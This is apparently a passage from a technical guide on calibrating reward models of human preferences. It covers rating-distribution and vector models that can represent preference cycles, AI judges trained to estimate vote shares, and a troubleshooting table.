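A spread without anchors made little difference on MultiPref and hurt results on HelpSteer2. Anchors helped on both, but it isn't clear whether they helped by fixing the spread. The Skywork model that supplied one set of anchors matched the human voters' choice 66.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Bradley-Terry, so the new model could have learned which answers are better from Skywork's labels. A Bradley-Terry model given the same labels would have been a fairer comparison.

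The gains were larger on RewardBench, where Skywork anchors raised accuracy from 72.6% to 82.9% after training on MultiPref. RewardBench has correctness labels, and the Skywork model scored 93.1% on it. The anchored models also did better in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, but another reward model scored those results. Lowering the scores of responses with a wide spread helped in best-of-n sampling.

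This kind of model still can't represent a cycle, because people always favour the answer with the higher average.

### Predicting a distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces each response's normal curve with a probability for every whole-number rating from 1 to 9. The probability of preferring A to B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn independently for B. A distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate.

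Such a model can even represent weak cycles. If the equally likely ratings of answers A, B and C are the payoffs of the three lotteries described earlier, each answer beats the next in a cycle 5/9 of the time. But the paper scores individual answers by their average rating, which is 5 for all three, so the scores don't show the cycle. Independent ratings also can't produce a three-way cycle in which every majority exceeds about 62%, so the model can't represent a 70% cycle.

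The formula allows ties. If A and B are each equally likely to receive any of the nine ratings, each beats the other 44.4% of the time, and they tie 11.1% of the time. To compare these figures with forced choices, an analyst has to decide how to divide the ties.

Here too, extra labels anchor the scale. Training steers the model towards rating responses labelled good from 7 to 9, normal ones from 4 to 6 and bad ones from 1 to 3. Without this step, the 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error on RewardBench was 10.6%, instead of the 5.2% reported earlier. Both figures measure agreement with quality labels, not with how often people choose each answer.

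Replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry's on the same 32-billion-parameter base model lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%. On PPE-Preference, the only one of the paper's benchmarks built from Arena votes, the best version matched 65.3% of choices, while a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek matched 68.3%. The two models differ in many ways besides the loss, but the result gives no reason to expect rating distributions to predict people's choices better than Bradley-Terry does.

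### Giving each response a vector

Strong cycles call for a model that doesn't reduce a response to one score or one distribution of ratings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, response A has two numbers, x(A) and y(A), and

log-odds of A over B = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

If y is 1 for every response, this is x(A) − x(B), the Bradley-Terry model. Letting y vary makes cycles possible. Take these three responses:

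| Response | x | y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.866 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.866 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The log-odds of A over B are (−0.866) × (−0.5) − (−0.5) × 0.866, or 0.866. The log-odds of B over C, 0.866 × 1 − (−0.5) × 0, and of C over A, 0 × (−0.5) − 1 × (−0.866), are also 0.866. Each of these choices therefore has a probability of 70.4%. Shortening the vectors by about 1% lowers that to exactly 70%, which reproduces the cycle for which Bradley-Terry could only predict 50%.

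The three vectors, drawn as arrows, are 120 degrees apart, and the log-odds depend on the angle between two arrows. For vectors with more numbers, the log-odds are the sum of the contributions from several such pairs of numbers. With enough numbers per vector, the model can match any set of pairwise choice frequencies between 0 and 100%, including chance variation in a small sample.

The scale of the log-odds can still be wrong, so temperature scaling remains useful. In training, Zhang and colleagues divide the log-odds by 0.1, which would turn the 70.4% above into 99.98%. If people are less decided than that, a separate part of the network, which sees only the prompt, has to shrink the log-odds again.

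On RewardBench, the vector model raised average accuracy over Bradley-Terry from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the results for the best of four vector lengths, but every length beat Bradley-Terry. The ability to represent cycles can't explain the gain, because RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the correct answer from two, and a single score per answer could get every such pair right. More likely, the longer output made the patterns in the training data easier to learn.

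Zhang and colleagues also tested both models on four sets of cyclic preferences. The vector model got 100% of comparisons right, while Bradley-Terry got between 50.0% and 62.9%. No ranking of three responses can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley-Terry could get at most about 67%. The researchers constructed the cycles from AI ratings in UltraFeedback, for example by judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. The test therefore confirms that the vector model can learn cycles but doesn't show whether people's votes contain them.

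A chatbot trained on cyclic preferences also needs a rule for what to write. Zhang and colleagues reward each response by its average log-odds of being preferred to the chatbot's current responses. This reward favours B when the chatbot mostly writes C, then A once B is common. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the chatbot's average mix of responses over many rounds approaches one that no other chatbot beats on average. In this example, that mix would be equal parts A, B and C.

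In their experiments, this training made responses longer. After three rounds with the smaller reward models, GPT-4-turbo chose the chatbot's answers over its own 48.3% of the time with the vector model and 44.2% with Bradley-Terry. After a correction for length, the figures were 37.7% and 42.2%. Because an AI judged the answers, these percentages don't measure how often people would prefer them or whether they were correct.

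### Training AI judges to state the vote share

A judge that reads both answers together doesn't need to score either one, so its predictions can form cycles. But comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 judgements, whereas the vector model reads each answer once. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such judges to output an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the second answer.

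They used two settings with the same budget of 50,000 votes. In the first, the judge saw 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and learned to write the observed share. In the second, it saw 50,000 prompts with one vote each and learned by reinforcement. If the judge states a probability p, and y is 1 when the voter chose the second answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Single votes are enough because this reward is highest, on average, when p is the true frequency. If 70% of people choose the second answer, a judge that outputs 70% gets an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for outputting 100% and 0.75 for outputting 50%. A second version used the logarithm of the probability given to the voter's choice, with probabilities clipped at 0.1% and 99.9%. It did worse, possibly because large penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable.

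The table compares the judges with an untrained judge, whose probability comes from how likely it is to output the token "A" or "B". The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between a judge's probability and the share of ten votes.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: typical error | Gemma-2-9B: ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B: typical error | Qwen-2.5-7B: ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 34 points | 12.9% | 42 points | 21.0% |
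| Temperature scaling | 29 points | 8.3% | 34 points | 15.3% |
| Ten votes per prompt | 31 points | 9.7% | 34 points | 13.4% |
| One vote per prompt | 28 points | 8.8% | 30 points | 10.2% |

Temperature scaling gave Gemma the lowest calibration error and took a fraction of the compute. Reinforcement learning lowered Qwen's calibration error more, and it also improved the verdicts, which temperature scaling can't do. With reinforcement learning, Gemma's agreement with the majority rose from 80.7% to 87.1%, and the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped rose from 80% to 89%. But a typical error of 28 points is still large. Even if sampling noise in the ten votes were as large as possible, about 23 points would remain.

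The comparison favours spreading votes over many prompts, though the two settings also used different training methods. A bigger reservation is that Gemini-2.5-Flash cast all the votes while playing randomly chosen personas, so the errors in the table measure agreement with simulated voters rather than people.

Li and colleagues tested the judges on PandaLM, where three people had judged each pair. The Gemma judge trained on single votes agreed with 73.2% of the majority verdicts, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. These figures measure how often a judge picks the majority's choice, but they don't show whether its stated probabilities match people's vote shares. On JudgeBench, which has correctness labels, the same Gemma judge scored 46.6%, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 44.6%. A developer who wants to predict human vote shares could train with the same reward on real human votes, one per pair, and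 keep some pairs with several votes for testing.

### Symptoms and first remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted log-odds are too large or too small by the same factor everywhere | Overfitting to single votes, or too strong a penalty on large scores | Divide the scores by a temperature fitted on separate votes |
| Small gaps look right, but large ones are overconfident | Careless votes, or a link that isn't logistic | Add attention checks, then fit a more flexible increasing curve |
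| Predictions improve when ties are dropped from the test | Training and testing count ties differently | Use one rule for both, or a tie model |
| Two people agree on pairs in the 70% bin much more than 58% of the time | The model can't tell one-sided pairs from close ones | Train on every vote instead of majorities, and add more varied pairs |
| The model overrates one chatbot on most prompts | It rewards a habit, such as emoji use, more than people do | Collect votes on that chatbot's answers, or adjust its scores and retrain |
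| Calibration is good on old answers but poor after reinforcement learning | The new answers differ from those in the training data | Collect votes on the new answers and retrain |
| Log-odds don't add up, but majorities still give a ranking | Some answers are near-duplicates, or divide opinion more than others | Compare the important pairs directly, then try a Gaussian model or a pairwise judge |
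| Majorities form a cycle that persists with more votes | People apply different criteria to different pairs, or groups rank the answers differently | Use a vector model or a pairwise judge |
| Pairs are calibrated, but first choices from a list are not | Similar answers divide the votes between them | Use the scores only for pairs, or model choices from lists directly |
| One person's votes on different pairs are correlated | Lasting differences between people | Record which votes share an annotator, then fit an ensemble or separate scores for groups |
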